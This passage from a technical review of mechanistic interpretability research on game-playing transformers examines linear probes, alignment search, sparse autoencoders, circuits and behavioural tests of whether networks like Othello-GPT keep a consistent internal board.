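which grows as the coordinate varies less. Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. The table compares a direction that the network uses with an unrelated one that hardly varies.

| Direction | Variance | Covariance | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the network | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.076 |
| Unrelated | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

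Without the penalty, the probe points mostly along the unrelated direction. This barely affects its readings, because the coordinate along that direction varies by only about 0.01 and changes the reading by about the same amount. But an edit along the probe mostly changes something the network ignores. The penalty removes nearly all of the probe's weight on the unrelated direction and leaves most of the weight on the direction the network uses.

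### Two tests with a known target

To check their probes against a direction chosen for its effect on the output, Emneby and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger and colleagues developed. It needs a base input, a source input and a direction v of length 1. It replaces the base activation's component along v with the source's:

x′ = x_base + (v·x_source − v·x_base)v

The rest of the network then runs as usual. Gradient descent adjusts v to bring the output as close as possible to what it should be if the base input had the source's value of the variable. The method can also swap several coordinates at once. It is the linear version of the alignment maps described earlier, and it does not measure how well v can predict the variable.

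The first test used a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. An observer can use the symbols so far to work out the probability of each state. These probabilities form the belief state, which contains all the information past symbols give about future ones. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and each emits its own symbol 85% of the time and each of the other two symbols 7.5% of the time. If the first symbol observed is the first state's own, the belief state becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

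In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from a three-state process. Linear probes recovered the belief state almost perfectly, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network used the probes' directions. Emneby and colleagues later tested this on the same network, where they could compute the correct prediction for any belief state.

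Their second test used the language model Llama-2-7B and prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They swapped the activations' components along one direction between prompts about two people, then checked whether the predicted decade changed to that of the person whose component was swapped in. The table reports mean squared errors, and its last column gives the angle to the direction found by distributed alignment search.

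| Test | Method | Reading error | Edit error | Variance along direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | Alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | Alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

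In both tests, the least-squares probe was the most accurate for reading the state but the worst for editing it. On Llama-2-7B, its edit error was the same as with no edit. More surprisingly, the ridge probes came close to alignment search at editing, although each was trained only to read. The edit results were used only to choose λ from about a dozen values.

The usual check for overfitting would have caught the problem in only one of the tests. When the researchers held out a fifth of the Llama data, the least-squares probe's reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's barely changed. In the hidden Markov model, the least-squares probe remained about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, but edits made with it still had no effect.

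The result for the hidden Markov model may be partly a numerical artifact. More than 90% of the least-squares probe's squared weight lay on one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, which could be little more than rounding error. The researchers used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling noise cannot explain the covariance, and they don't identify its source. The Llama result doesn't depend on a single such direction, but its improvement is smaller. The predicted decade missed its target by about 3.7 decades without an edit, 2.7 with the ridge probe and 2.5 with alignment search, based on the square roots of the squared errors.

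The lack of regularization does not seem to explain the failed edits in Rayworld, even though the linear probes there were fitted by least squares. Brodjian and colleagues also tried editing along the directions in which the average activation moves when a disc's position changes. These directions depend on covariance and do not involve dividing by the variance of the activations, so they avoid the problem, but the edits still failed, with a best index of −0.02. The formula also does not apply directly to most board probes, which predict categories and are trained with a different loss.

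### When a patch works by another route

Because alignment search trains a direction to change the output, it may find one that does so in a way the network normally doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x using three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The network copies x through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with x but has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and a researcher patches along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not change h₃. The patch changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the intended result, but it occurs only because the patch activated h₂, which no ordinary input does.

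The conference version of the paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which Geiger co-wrote, reports a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The researchers used sentences in which one of two named people gives something away and the next word should be the other person's name. They used alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names, then measured how much a patch reduced the gap between the two names' scores. A reduction of over 100% means the patch reversed the model's preference.

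| Where they patched | Full direction | Without the part that later weights ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units of the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Most of the effect in the MLP depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, as with h₁. Patching all the MLP's hidden units at once had almost no effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test.

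Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. The MLP patch changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction would probably not work for other facts, and that alignment search needs many training examples and separate test examples.

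Their main objection is that the test can reject a correct direction. In the copying network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shorter vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8. But the result depends on the vector's length. Rescaling the vector to length 1 changes the output to 5, so the correct direction passes. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes after rescaling, because in this network the remaining part always points along the output weights. The copying network is therefore an example of how a patch can mislead, but it can't be used to check whether the test detects misleading patches.

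Another interpretation is that the misleading patch separates two real pathways that normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a network would then have to contain such a pair.

Emneby and colleagues argue that their patches limit this risk because they copy values that occur for real people. This precaution is not enough, because the patch in the copying network also copies a value that occurs for a real input. A better reason to trust their result is that they patched the residual stream, where most Othello edits are also made. Makelov and colleagues recommend this because everything a layer passes on at that position goes through the residual stream, so nothing can bypass the patch. They also recommend checking how the network writes and reads the direction, rather than relying only on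 the final output.

### Editing one game with another game's probe

An edit can also work even if its direction only roughly matches the best one. *MetaOthello* trained each network on a mixture of standard Othello and one of three variants. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of an outflanked line. In DelFlank, a move removes the outflanked discs from the board, and a player may place a disc next to any of their own. Iago keeps the standard rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

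The researchers trained separate linear probes for each game on the same network and compared their directions by cosine similarity. The similarity to standard Othello was about 0.95 for NoMidFlip in the early and late layers, but only about 0.67 for DelFlank. For Iago it was 0.03, no higher than for random directions. Applying a single rotation per layer raised the Iago similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions after the same procedure.

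The standard Othello probe could nevertheless edit a DelFlank board nearly as well as DelFlank's own probe. The researchers conclude that the network uses a largely shared representation of the board for both games, but the strength of the edits makes this less certain. The researchers multiplied each direction by five and added it at all eight layers, which they acknowledge may be more than necessary. With a similarity of 0.67, about two thirds of the added vector lies along the matching direction, which may be enough when the edit is this strong. Weaker edits would show more clearly whether the mismatch matters.

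The probes differed most on squares whose contents were most likely to differ between the two games. In the mixture with NoMidFlip, this likelihood explained 95% of the variation across squares in how much the probe directions differed at layer 8. The network also used a separate signal for which game it was playing. Changing that signal at layer 5 made the network predict more NoMidFlip moves but hardly changed the NoMidFlip board that the probes read, even on squares whose contents differed between the games.

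In the mixture with DelFlank, the same kind of edit at layer 5 had essentially no effect. Long sequences that are legal in both games almost always come from standard Othello. On these sequences, the DelFlank probe at layer 5 was 67% accurate, compared with about 99% for the standard probe. Changing the signal at layer 2 shifted the predictions towards DelFlank moves and raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy at layer 5 to 77%.

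## Grading unsupervised features and circuits against the known board

Training a probe requires choosing in advance which fact to look for, whereas unsupervised methods search a network's activations for recurring structure that researchers interpret afterwards. In language models, this interpretation relies heavily on judgement. Karvonen's post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes the usual check, in which someone looks at the inputs that activate a feature and judges whether they seem to have anything in common. When crowd workers rated one new method this way, the results were not statistically significant. Board games allow a stricter check, because a program can list the true properties of every position and compare them with the active features.

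### Sparse autoencoders

The most common of these methods is the sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each feature has a fixed direction d, and a small network computes its strength f from x. Strengths are never negative. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where x̂ is the approximation. The second term penalises large strengths and drives most of them to zero, so that only a few features are active at once.

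In early 2024, a group of researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on their own Othello network and looked for features that matched the state of a single square. They counted a feature as accurate if its AUROC was above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a feature is more active in a random position where the square is in that state than in one where it isn't, so 0.5 is chance. Of the 192 combinations of square and state, they excluded the 12 for the central squares, which even their probes classified poorly. The autoencoder had an accurate feature for only 9 of the remaining 180, all for "empty". Changing the autoencoder and the choice of layer raised the count to 33.

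The network was much weaker than Othello-GPT and predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, but another group reported similar results on Othello-GPT itself. The test also did not count features with a clear meaning that was not on the list, such as one that was active when all the squares from F2 to F6 held white discs.

### Coverage and reconstruction

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained over 500 sparse autoencoders for each of two networks, Othello-GPT and a chess network of the same size. They scored them in two ways, both based on precision and recall. A feature's precision for a property is the share of its active positions in which the property holds. Its recall is the share of positions with the property in which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them:

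F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Coverage is the best F1 score that any single feature reaches for a property, averaged over all properties. Board reconstruction uses many features together. The researchers found every feature that predicted some piece on some square with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games. In 1,000 other games, they put a piece on a square whenever a feature that predicted it was active, then computed the F1 score of the resulting board, not counting empty squares.

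| Score | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder, trained network | Sparse autoencoder, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Chess coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

A set of features can reconstruct the board well and still have low coverage. Suppose a feature is active only when D4 and E4 are both "mine", which happens in 30% of the positions where D4 is "mine". Its precision for D4 is 1 and its recall is 0.3, so its F1 score is only 0.46. But several such features, each pairing D4 with a different square, could together identify nearly every position where D4 is "mine".

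As with probes, the scores depend on what one can predict without a board. The researchers left out chess pieces that were still on their starting squares. An autoencoder on the chess network's first layer, which contains very little board information, scored 0.01 for reconstruction under this rule and 0.52 when they counted the unmoved pieces.

Comparison with the known board also revealed differences that the usual measures miss. Autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on how few features were active and how well the network worked with the approximated activations, but the larger ones scored higher on both board measures. Reconstruction of more abstract chess properties varied widely, with an F1 score of 0.92 for whether an en passant capture (a special pawn capture) was available but only 0.20 for whether any piece was pinned, meaning that moving it would expose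 a more valuable piece.

### What explains the gap

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their autoencoders miss some of the information in the network. The reconstruction scores are consistent with this, but low coverage has other possible causes. Karvonen acknowledges in a post that nobody knows the highest possible coverage, and that even a faithful autoencoder might score well below 1.

The sparsity penalty can favour features that combine squares. Suppose the penalty is λ times the sum of the feature strengths, and an activation is d₁ + d₂, where the two directions have length 1 and are perpendicular. Two separate features of strength 1 describe the activation exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature along (d₁ + d₂)/√2 with strength √2 also describes it exactly, but with a penalty of about 1.41λ. If two squares are often in the same state, training can therefore produce one feature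 for the pair even when the network stores the squares separately.

The scoring may be another cause. Cao and colleagues found that the Othello version of the test divides by all 192 properties although it leaves out the 64 for empty squares, so coverage cannot exceed 128/192, or 0.667. If this also applies to the published score of 0.52, the corrected figure would be 0.78. The linear probe's 0.99 cannot have come from the same calculation, so the gap in coverage is probably smaller than the table shows. The reconstruction scores do not have this problem.

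Reconstruction scores also depend on the autoencoder's design. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs with 8,192 features each, choosing versions with similar numbers of active features (between 184 and 260 on average). The scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. An average position has only about 34 discs, so even the high-scoring designs activate many more features than a simple list of occupied squares would need.

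*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) argues for using sparse autoencoders rather than linear probes on Othello-GPT, because autoencoders separate compositional features better and probes mainly find what is useful for classification. The scores above measure how well each method recovers squares that a researcher listed in advance, so they do not refute this argument. They do show that probes are better for reading the state of a particular square. Autoencoders have also done badly when used to edit a model's internal state, as in the chess experiments of Davis, Ferrer and Sukthankar.

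A master's thesis by Zhang (2026, not the Zhang who studied Atari networks), *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, makes it less likely that poor training explains the hard-to-read features. The thesis studies a 6 × 6 Othello network whose highest-scoring moves were legal 99.62% of the time. With the sparse replacements in place, the figure stayed between 99.3% and 99.6% at every layer. Zhang then tried to predict when each feature was active using decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions, here about the game. The trees reached an F1 score above 0.99 for 35.8% of the autoencoder features in layer 1 and 6.8% in layer 6.

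For transcoders, which approximate a layer's MLP step instead of its residual stream, the share fell from 58.1% to 1.8%. More flexible models did not help much, and Zhang concludes that describing between 13% and 20% of the features requires facts that were not on the list. Researchers still have to supply the facts used to grade features, even when an unsupervised method finds those features without labels.

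### Comparing networks with one another

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, used no board labels. They trained seven kinds of language model (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on Othello games. Every kind had an error rate below 0.1% when trained on about 20 million games of random legal moves. They then tested whether different models had learned similar representations.

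Their method comes from research on translation. If F₁ and F₂ contain the final-layer activations of two models, they look for a linear map W that minimises

‖WF₁ − F₂‖

The supervised version fits W, which maps one model's activations to the other's, using pairs of activations from the same moves of the same games. The unsupervised version has no such pairs. It trains a second network to distinguish the mapped activations of one model from the real activations of the other, and trains W to make them harder to distinguish. A further step refines W using the best matches.

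Yuan and Søgaard argue that this avoids three weaknesses of probes: they can rely on spurious correlations, they do not show how information is arranged as a whole, and they detect only some of the properties a world model should have. The abstract reports up to 99% accuracy for "unsupervised grounding", but the detailed results are average cosine similarities between aligned activations, not accuracies. These ranged from 73% to 97% without supervision and from 69% to 93% with it.

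These numbers are weaker evidence for a shared board than the paper claims. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games made illegal predictions between 27% and 38% of the time, so they did not share an accurate representation of the position. The final layer is also a poor place to look for a board, because each model's move scores are a weighted sum of its activations there. Two models that predict similar moves will therefore have partly similar final activations after a linear map, whatever they computed earlier. Move number and the latest move could also raise the similarity, and the paper did not compare these models with untrained networks.

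Surprisingly, for BART and Mistral on random games, the unsupervised map scored 97.2% and the supervised one 79.1%, although only the supervised map learned from correct pairs. The score may therefore partly reflect something other than whether the two models represent the same position similarly.

The known board would allow a stricter test. Researchers could train a board probe on one model, use W to map another model's activations into the first model's space, and count how many squares the probe gets right.

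### Empty squares and flipped discs

To explain how a network computes its features, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of attention heads and neurons that together carry out a step of the computation. The simplest known circuit in Othello-GPT finds the empty squares. A square stays occupied once it has been played, so the network only has to collect the earlier moves.

Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer mark played squares as no longer empty. They calculated from the weights alone what a head adds to later positions when it attends to a given move. This contribution pointed almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 over the 60 playable squares. They also compared 4,569 games containing a particular move with versions in which another legal move replaced it. Some heads responded to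 moves made by the player whose turn it was, and others to the opponent's moves. A probe classified squares as empty or occupied with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9% after it.

Ownership is harder, because it depends on every flip so far. A person would update the board after each move and start from the result next time. A transformer cannot do this over a whole game, because it finishes computing the board in its middle or later layers, and the early layers at the next move cannot read that result.

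It was therefore surprising that Nanda and colleagues could also read which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score of up to 97%. To test whether the network used this information, they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs and scored the predictions against a board on which it had not flipped. The predictions averaged 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 for the null intervention. The flip information affects the predicted moves, though less reliably than direct edits to ownership, which left 0.10 errors.

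Cao and colleagues checked the flips by comparing matched moves in 1,000 positions. In each position, one move flipped exactly one disc, and another legal move could not affect that disc along any line. The board probe's scores for the disc clearly separated the two cases.

The network may not need the whole board for every prediction. In the late positions mentioned earlier, where legal moves appear in an earlier layer than the full board, Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may combine whether a square is empty with simple clues, such as whether it is on the border or surrounded by the player's discs. It is unclear why the probes become less accurate at this stage of the game. The network may compute the board less accurately because shortcuts are good enough, or it may have learned shortcuts because the board is hard to compute.

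### A bag of heuristics

If the network cannot update one board from move to move, it needs another way to determine who owns each disc. Researchers who reverse-engineered parts of Othello-GPT in 2024 proposed that it combines many local rules of thumb, which they called a bag of heuristics. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the 2024 examples, a neuron in layer 2. When a player has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, this neuron pushes the board representation towards "yours" on B4, C4 and D4. It does this regardless of who owned the discs, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct the result.

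Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. They trained a decision tree for each MLP neuron to predict its activation from the true board, the latest move and the discs just flipped. Each tree was at most four splits deep. In layer 6, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal, such as a diagonal line of discs ending in one of the player's own.

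The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the well-described neurons with their trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed those neurons. The replacement test somewhat favors the trees, because they received the true board rather than the network's own version of it, which may contain mistakes.

A more specific test switched off only the neurons for one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a move legal. This should lower the move's probability when the diagonal makes it legal (the target cases), but not when a row or column does (the controls). Outside the centre of the board, the probability fell by an average of 0.062 in the target cases and 0.031 in the controls. It fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the target cases and 0.8% of the controls. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons have the specific role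 that their trees describe. But the move usually kept much of its probability, so other parts of the network must support it too.

The trees also leave out some mechanisms, such as the circuits Singh and colleagues mention that carry changes of ownership across moves. Maar (2025) describes these circuits in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*.

### Heuristics and the board

The heuristics are compatible with a board representation. The neuron for A4 changes the same directions that board probes read, and the later pattern neurons respond to the states of particular squares. Many imperfect rules could together build a board representation between these two stages. The successful edits described earlier support this, especially those to boards that no game can reach. Zhang instead treats the heuristics as a reason to doubt that Othello-GPT has a clean model of the board, and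 cites Yuan and Søgaard for the same view, although their paper argues that the networks do learn the board.

Othello-GPT has no built-in way to apply one set of weights to every square, so even an exact algorithm might need a separate copy for each place. A rule that applies to only one part of the board is therefore not strong evidence of a crude method either. The rule for A4 is a heuristic because it is sometimes wrong.

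The heuristics account conflicts with the stronger claim that the network has learned the flipping rule in general and applies it everywhere. The account also predicts that errors will cluster in unusual positions, where the heuristics give conflicting results and too few layers remain to resolve the conflict. Researchers can look for such errors with behavioural tests.

A bag of heuristics could also maintain several partial boards instead of one. To check for this, Singh and colleagues removed the probe's directions for each square from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. Its accuracy was 33%, which they take to confirm that the board representation is unique. That figure is suspiciously low, because always answering "empty" would be right about 47% of the time. Unless the test gave the three labels equal weight, the new probe was probably badly fitted. The test would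 also miss a second copy stored in a nonlinear form.

### Detecting illegal moves

Cao and colleagues asked whether Othello-GPT's activations also show when a move breaks the rules. They distinguished three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without outflanking anything, and playing a move legal only for the opponent. They replaced one move in each of a set of ordinary games with an illegal one, then read the activation at that move after layer 6.

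A linear probe separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 89%. A probe that also classified the kind of violation was right 78% of the time. It was least accurate on moves to occupied squares, even though this is the easiest violation for a person to spot and other probes decoded occupancy almost perfectly. As a control, the researchers compared pairs of legal moves from the same games, and the AUROC was close to the expected 0.5.

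They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation travels from one move to the next:

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

where zₜ is the activation at move t. Subtracting the average for that move number in legal games, dividing by the standard deviation and reversing the sign gives a score gₜ, which is high when the step is unusually short. The detector then compares the four scores from move t onwards with the four before it:

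Sₜ = √2 × (average of gₜ to gₜ₊₃ − average of gₜ₋₄ to gₜ₋₁)

A high value of Sₜ suggests that move t was illegal. The AUROC was about 0.68 overall, 0.76 for moves that outflank nothing and 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. When the step lengths were computed from sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations, the best of eight designs raised the AUROC to about 0.75. The researchers chose that design by its score on the same 500 games, so the true improvement may be smaller.

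This is well above chance but far from good enough for a usable alarm. At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose for the raw activations, the detector caught 66% of the illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of the legal ones. When Othello-GPT generated 1,000 games, about 11.5% contained an illegal move, which works out to roughly one illegal move in every 500. If the detector worked equally well on those games, it would raise about 240 false alarms for every correct one.

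The detector might work less well on illegal moves that the network generates itself. In the test, the researchers inserted the illegal moves, and Othello-GPT had never received one in training, so the detector may partly respond to unfamiliar input. When the network generates an illegal move, the cause may be an error in its internal board, and the move would look legal on that board. The detector also needs the three moves that follow, so it can't flag an illegal move immediately. In the test, those three moves came from the original game and did not always fit the altered board, which may have added to the signal.

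Cao and colleagues leave to future work the causal question of whether pushing the activations towards a particular kind of violation would make the network predict such a move. The answer would be easy to grade using the rules of the game. For instance, an edit along the wrong-turn direction should raise the probability of moves that are legal only for the opponent, but not the probability of occupied squares.

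## Behavioural tests of whether the model keeps one consistent board

Many researchers describe Othello-GPT as making predictions in two steps, which Singh and colleagues summarise as updating its board and then using it to find the legal moves. If this is right, two games that reach the same position should lead to the same predictions, whatever the order of the moves. Researchers can check this without looking inside the network.

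*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (Toshniwal, 2022) uses prompts to test whether chess models keep track of pieces. In one chess notation, a move consists of a starting square and an ending square, so "e2e4" moves the piece on e2 to e4. If a prompt stops after the starting square, the model has to complete the move, and a legal ending square suggests that it has tracked the piece.

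Legal predictions can be weak evidence that a model keeps a consistent board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simplified Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, yet if the columns are 1,000 squares high, it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

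### Same board, same continuations

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations instead of single moves. In their tests, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every move a probability above a threshold of 0.01.

The compression test uses two move sequences that lead to the same board. In Othello, "C4, C3, D3" and "D3, C3, C4" are such a pair. In both, the disc on D4 flips three times and ends up black, and White can then play only C5 or E3. A model that accepts both replies after the first sequence but only C5 after the second fails the test. It also fails if the continuations it accepts after the two sequences differ later in the game.

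The distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different boards. After "C4, C3", Black can play C2, D3, E6 or F5. After "C4, C5", Black can play B6, C6, D6, E6 or F6. The moves C2, D3 and F5 therefore distinguish the first board from the second. E6 is legal on both, so a continuation that starts with E6 distinguishes them only at a later move. The shortest continuations that are legal on the first board but not on the second form the true boundary, and the model's accepted continuations define a boundary in the same way. The scores are

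recall = share of the true boundary that the model accepts only after the first sequence

precision = share of the model's boundary that is legal only on the first board

Suppose a model makes one mistake and also accepts F5 after "C4, C5". If we count only single moves, its recall is 2/3 and its precision is 1. The Connect-4 model has a recall of 0, because it accepts the same continuations everywhere.

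When two sequences lead to the same board, the true boundary is empty, so any difference in which continuations the model accepts is an error. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the model after the first sequence and scored the pair 0 if the model rejected any of them after the second sequence. This rule is strict, since a pair would pass only 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% of the time if one continuation in ten contained a disagreement.

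### Random and championship games

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to the two Othello networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games passes almost perfectly, so its behaviour agrees with the probes. The original study had already found the championship network much worse, both in illegal moves (5.17% against 0.01%) and in squares misread by the best probes (9.4% against 1.7%), although Vafa and colleagues say that earlier measures had shown the two networks performing similarly.

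The championship network's low scores have several possible causes. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so a probability below 0.01 may mean that a move is bad rather than illegal. This would lower distinction recall even for a perfect predictor of championship play. Avoiding bad moves explains the compression score less well, because a good move on a given board is good regardless of how the players reached it. Another possible cause is that the test boards came from 1,000 simulated random games, which made them less familiar to the championship network than to the other network.

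In a second experiment, the networks generated whole games while the researchers replaced some of the networks' moves with random legal ones. The table gives the share of games in which every move was legal.

| Chance of replacing each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random games | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

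The results were similar when the replacement was the legal move that the network considered least likely.

The championship network's ordinary error rate explains much of its collapse. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves, the network chose about 54 of the 60 moves in a game. If 5.17% of its moves are illegal, a game stays legal with probability 0.9483⁵⁴ ≈ 6%, close to the 5% in the table. When they replaced half the moves, the same calculation gives 20%, but only 1% of games stayed legal, so unfamiliar positions also made the network worse. The perfect score without replacements may mean little, because a network that always plays its top move from the same starting position repeats a single game.

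The two networks were also trained on different amounts of data, one on about 140,000 championship games and the other on 20 million random ones. Results from chess suggest that this difference matters. In a 2026 study described below, two networks were trained on 500,000 games each and tested on new games of the same kind they were trained on. The one trained on random games played legal moves 96.3% of the time, and the one trained on high-quality games 96.4%. Training an Othello network on 140,000 random games would show how much of the contrast is due to the amount of data.

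In their paper on defining world models, Li and colleagues suggest that such failures could also reflect a local world model, which holds for only some states of the world. The championship network could have a usable representation of the board in familiar positions but not in others.

Behavioural and probe results conflict more clearly outside games. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for random walks through Manhattan. The network almost always produced a legal next turn, and a linear probe identified the current intersection with 99% accuracy, but the network's compression precision was only 0.50. That precision was 1.00 when they compared only the next turn.

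Rare mistakes could produce this gap. If each sampled route had 50 turns left, one disagreement in about 2,200 turns would make half the pairs fail. But the mistakes do not appear to be random. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed one street map from the network's routes and another from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate. The second map was much closer to the real one.

### Which boards a network treats as alike

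Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how trained networks learn a new task. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and further trained (fine-tuned) a network on 100 move sequences, each paired with the label of the board it led to. They did this with 100 sets of labels and compared the resulting predictions on other sequences.

If the network learns the labels by board, it should always give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board. For different boards, the labels should agree only by chance. The two scores are

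same-board score = P(same prediction | same board)

different-board score = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

both rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The table compares networks trained on Othello with untrained ones. The last two columns give the accuracy on a more natural new task, predicting whether black or white has more discs. Apart from the transformer, all the networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a running state.

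| Network | Same board, untrained | Same board, trained | Different boards, untrained | Different boards, trained | More discs, untrained | More discs, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 78.6% | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 | 81.6% | 93.7% |
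| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 | 82.1% | 97.0% |

The trained transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time, but training on Othello lowered its different-board score and did not improve its same-board score. The researchers conclude that these networks do not rely on the board when they learn something new.

The last two columns, by contrast, show that training on Othello reduced the transformer's errors from 24.6% to 4.4% and helped every network predict which colour had more discs. That depends on the flips, so the networks had evidently learned something about colours that helped with the new task.

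Random labels are a harder test, and an odd one for a network that stores the board square by square, because it will tend to give similar boards similar labels. This lowers its different-board score even if it stores every board perfectly. The fine-tuning examples also do little to favour the board over other information in the network's activations, such as the latest move. A low score is therefore weak evidence about how the network chooses moves in Othello.

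The untrained transformer's high same-board score suggests another problem with the test. The test used 210 ten-move openings, all reorderings of the same moves, along with their shorter beginnings. The researchers chose reorderings so that a network could not succeed only by tracking which moves had occurred. But the shorter beginnings contain different sets of moves, so this shortcut may still have worked for many pairs.

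Vafa and colleagues also argue that their scores predict how well networks learn natural board tasks. They combine the two scores into a ratio,

same-board score / (1 − different-board score)

and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 with accuracy on three tasks, leaving out the signs. Recalculating from their tables gives almost exactly these values, but all three are negative. Networks with a higher ratio did worse on the tasks, largely because the untrained RNN had by far the highest ratio. The correlations therefore do not support the test.

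The researchers also tested whether networks group positions by their legal moves instead of by board. For pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, the transformer's different-board score was 0.458, compared with 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. The other four networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned Mamba networks to predict the whole board, the incorrectly predicted boards often allowed exactly the same moves as the true ones.

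This fits the argument from causal states that prediction may require less than the full board. A transformer may need even less at any one position, since it can access the earlier moves again for its next prediction. But boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common, which could explain part of the gap. Comparing pairs that differ on the same number of squares would separate the two explanations. In Othello-GPT, at least, probes recover the state of nearly every square, so its activations contain much more than a list of legal moves.

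### Games that force a mistake

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for legal chess games that make a network break the rules. They call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so one counterexample disproves soundness.

They trained 24 transformers on random games or on games by humans and chess programs. An adversary played White, always legally, and the network replied as Black. The strongest adversary tried every legal move a and chose the one with the highest value of

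max P(b | moves so far, a), taken over all illegal replies b

Another adversary chose the move after which a linear board probe made the largest error. If the network uses the board that the probe reads to pick its moves, moves that lead to large probe errors should also lead to errors by the network.

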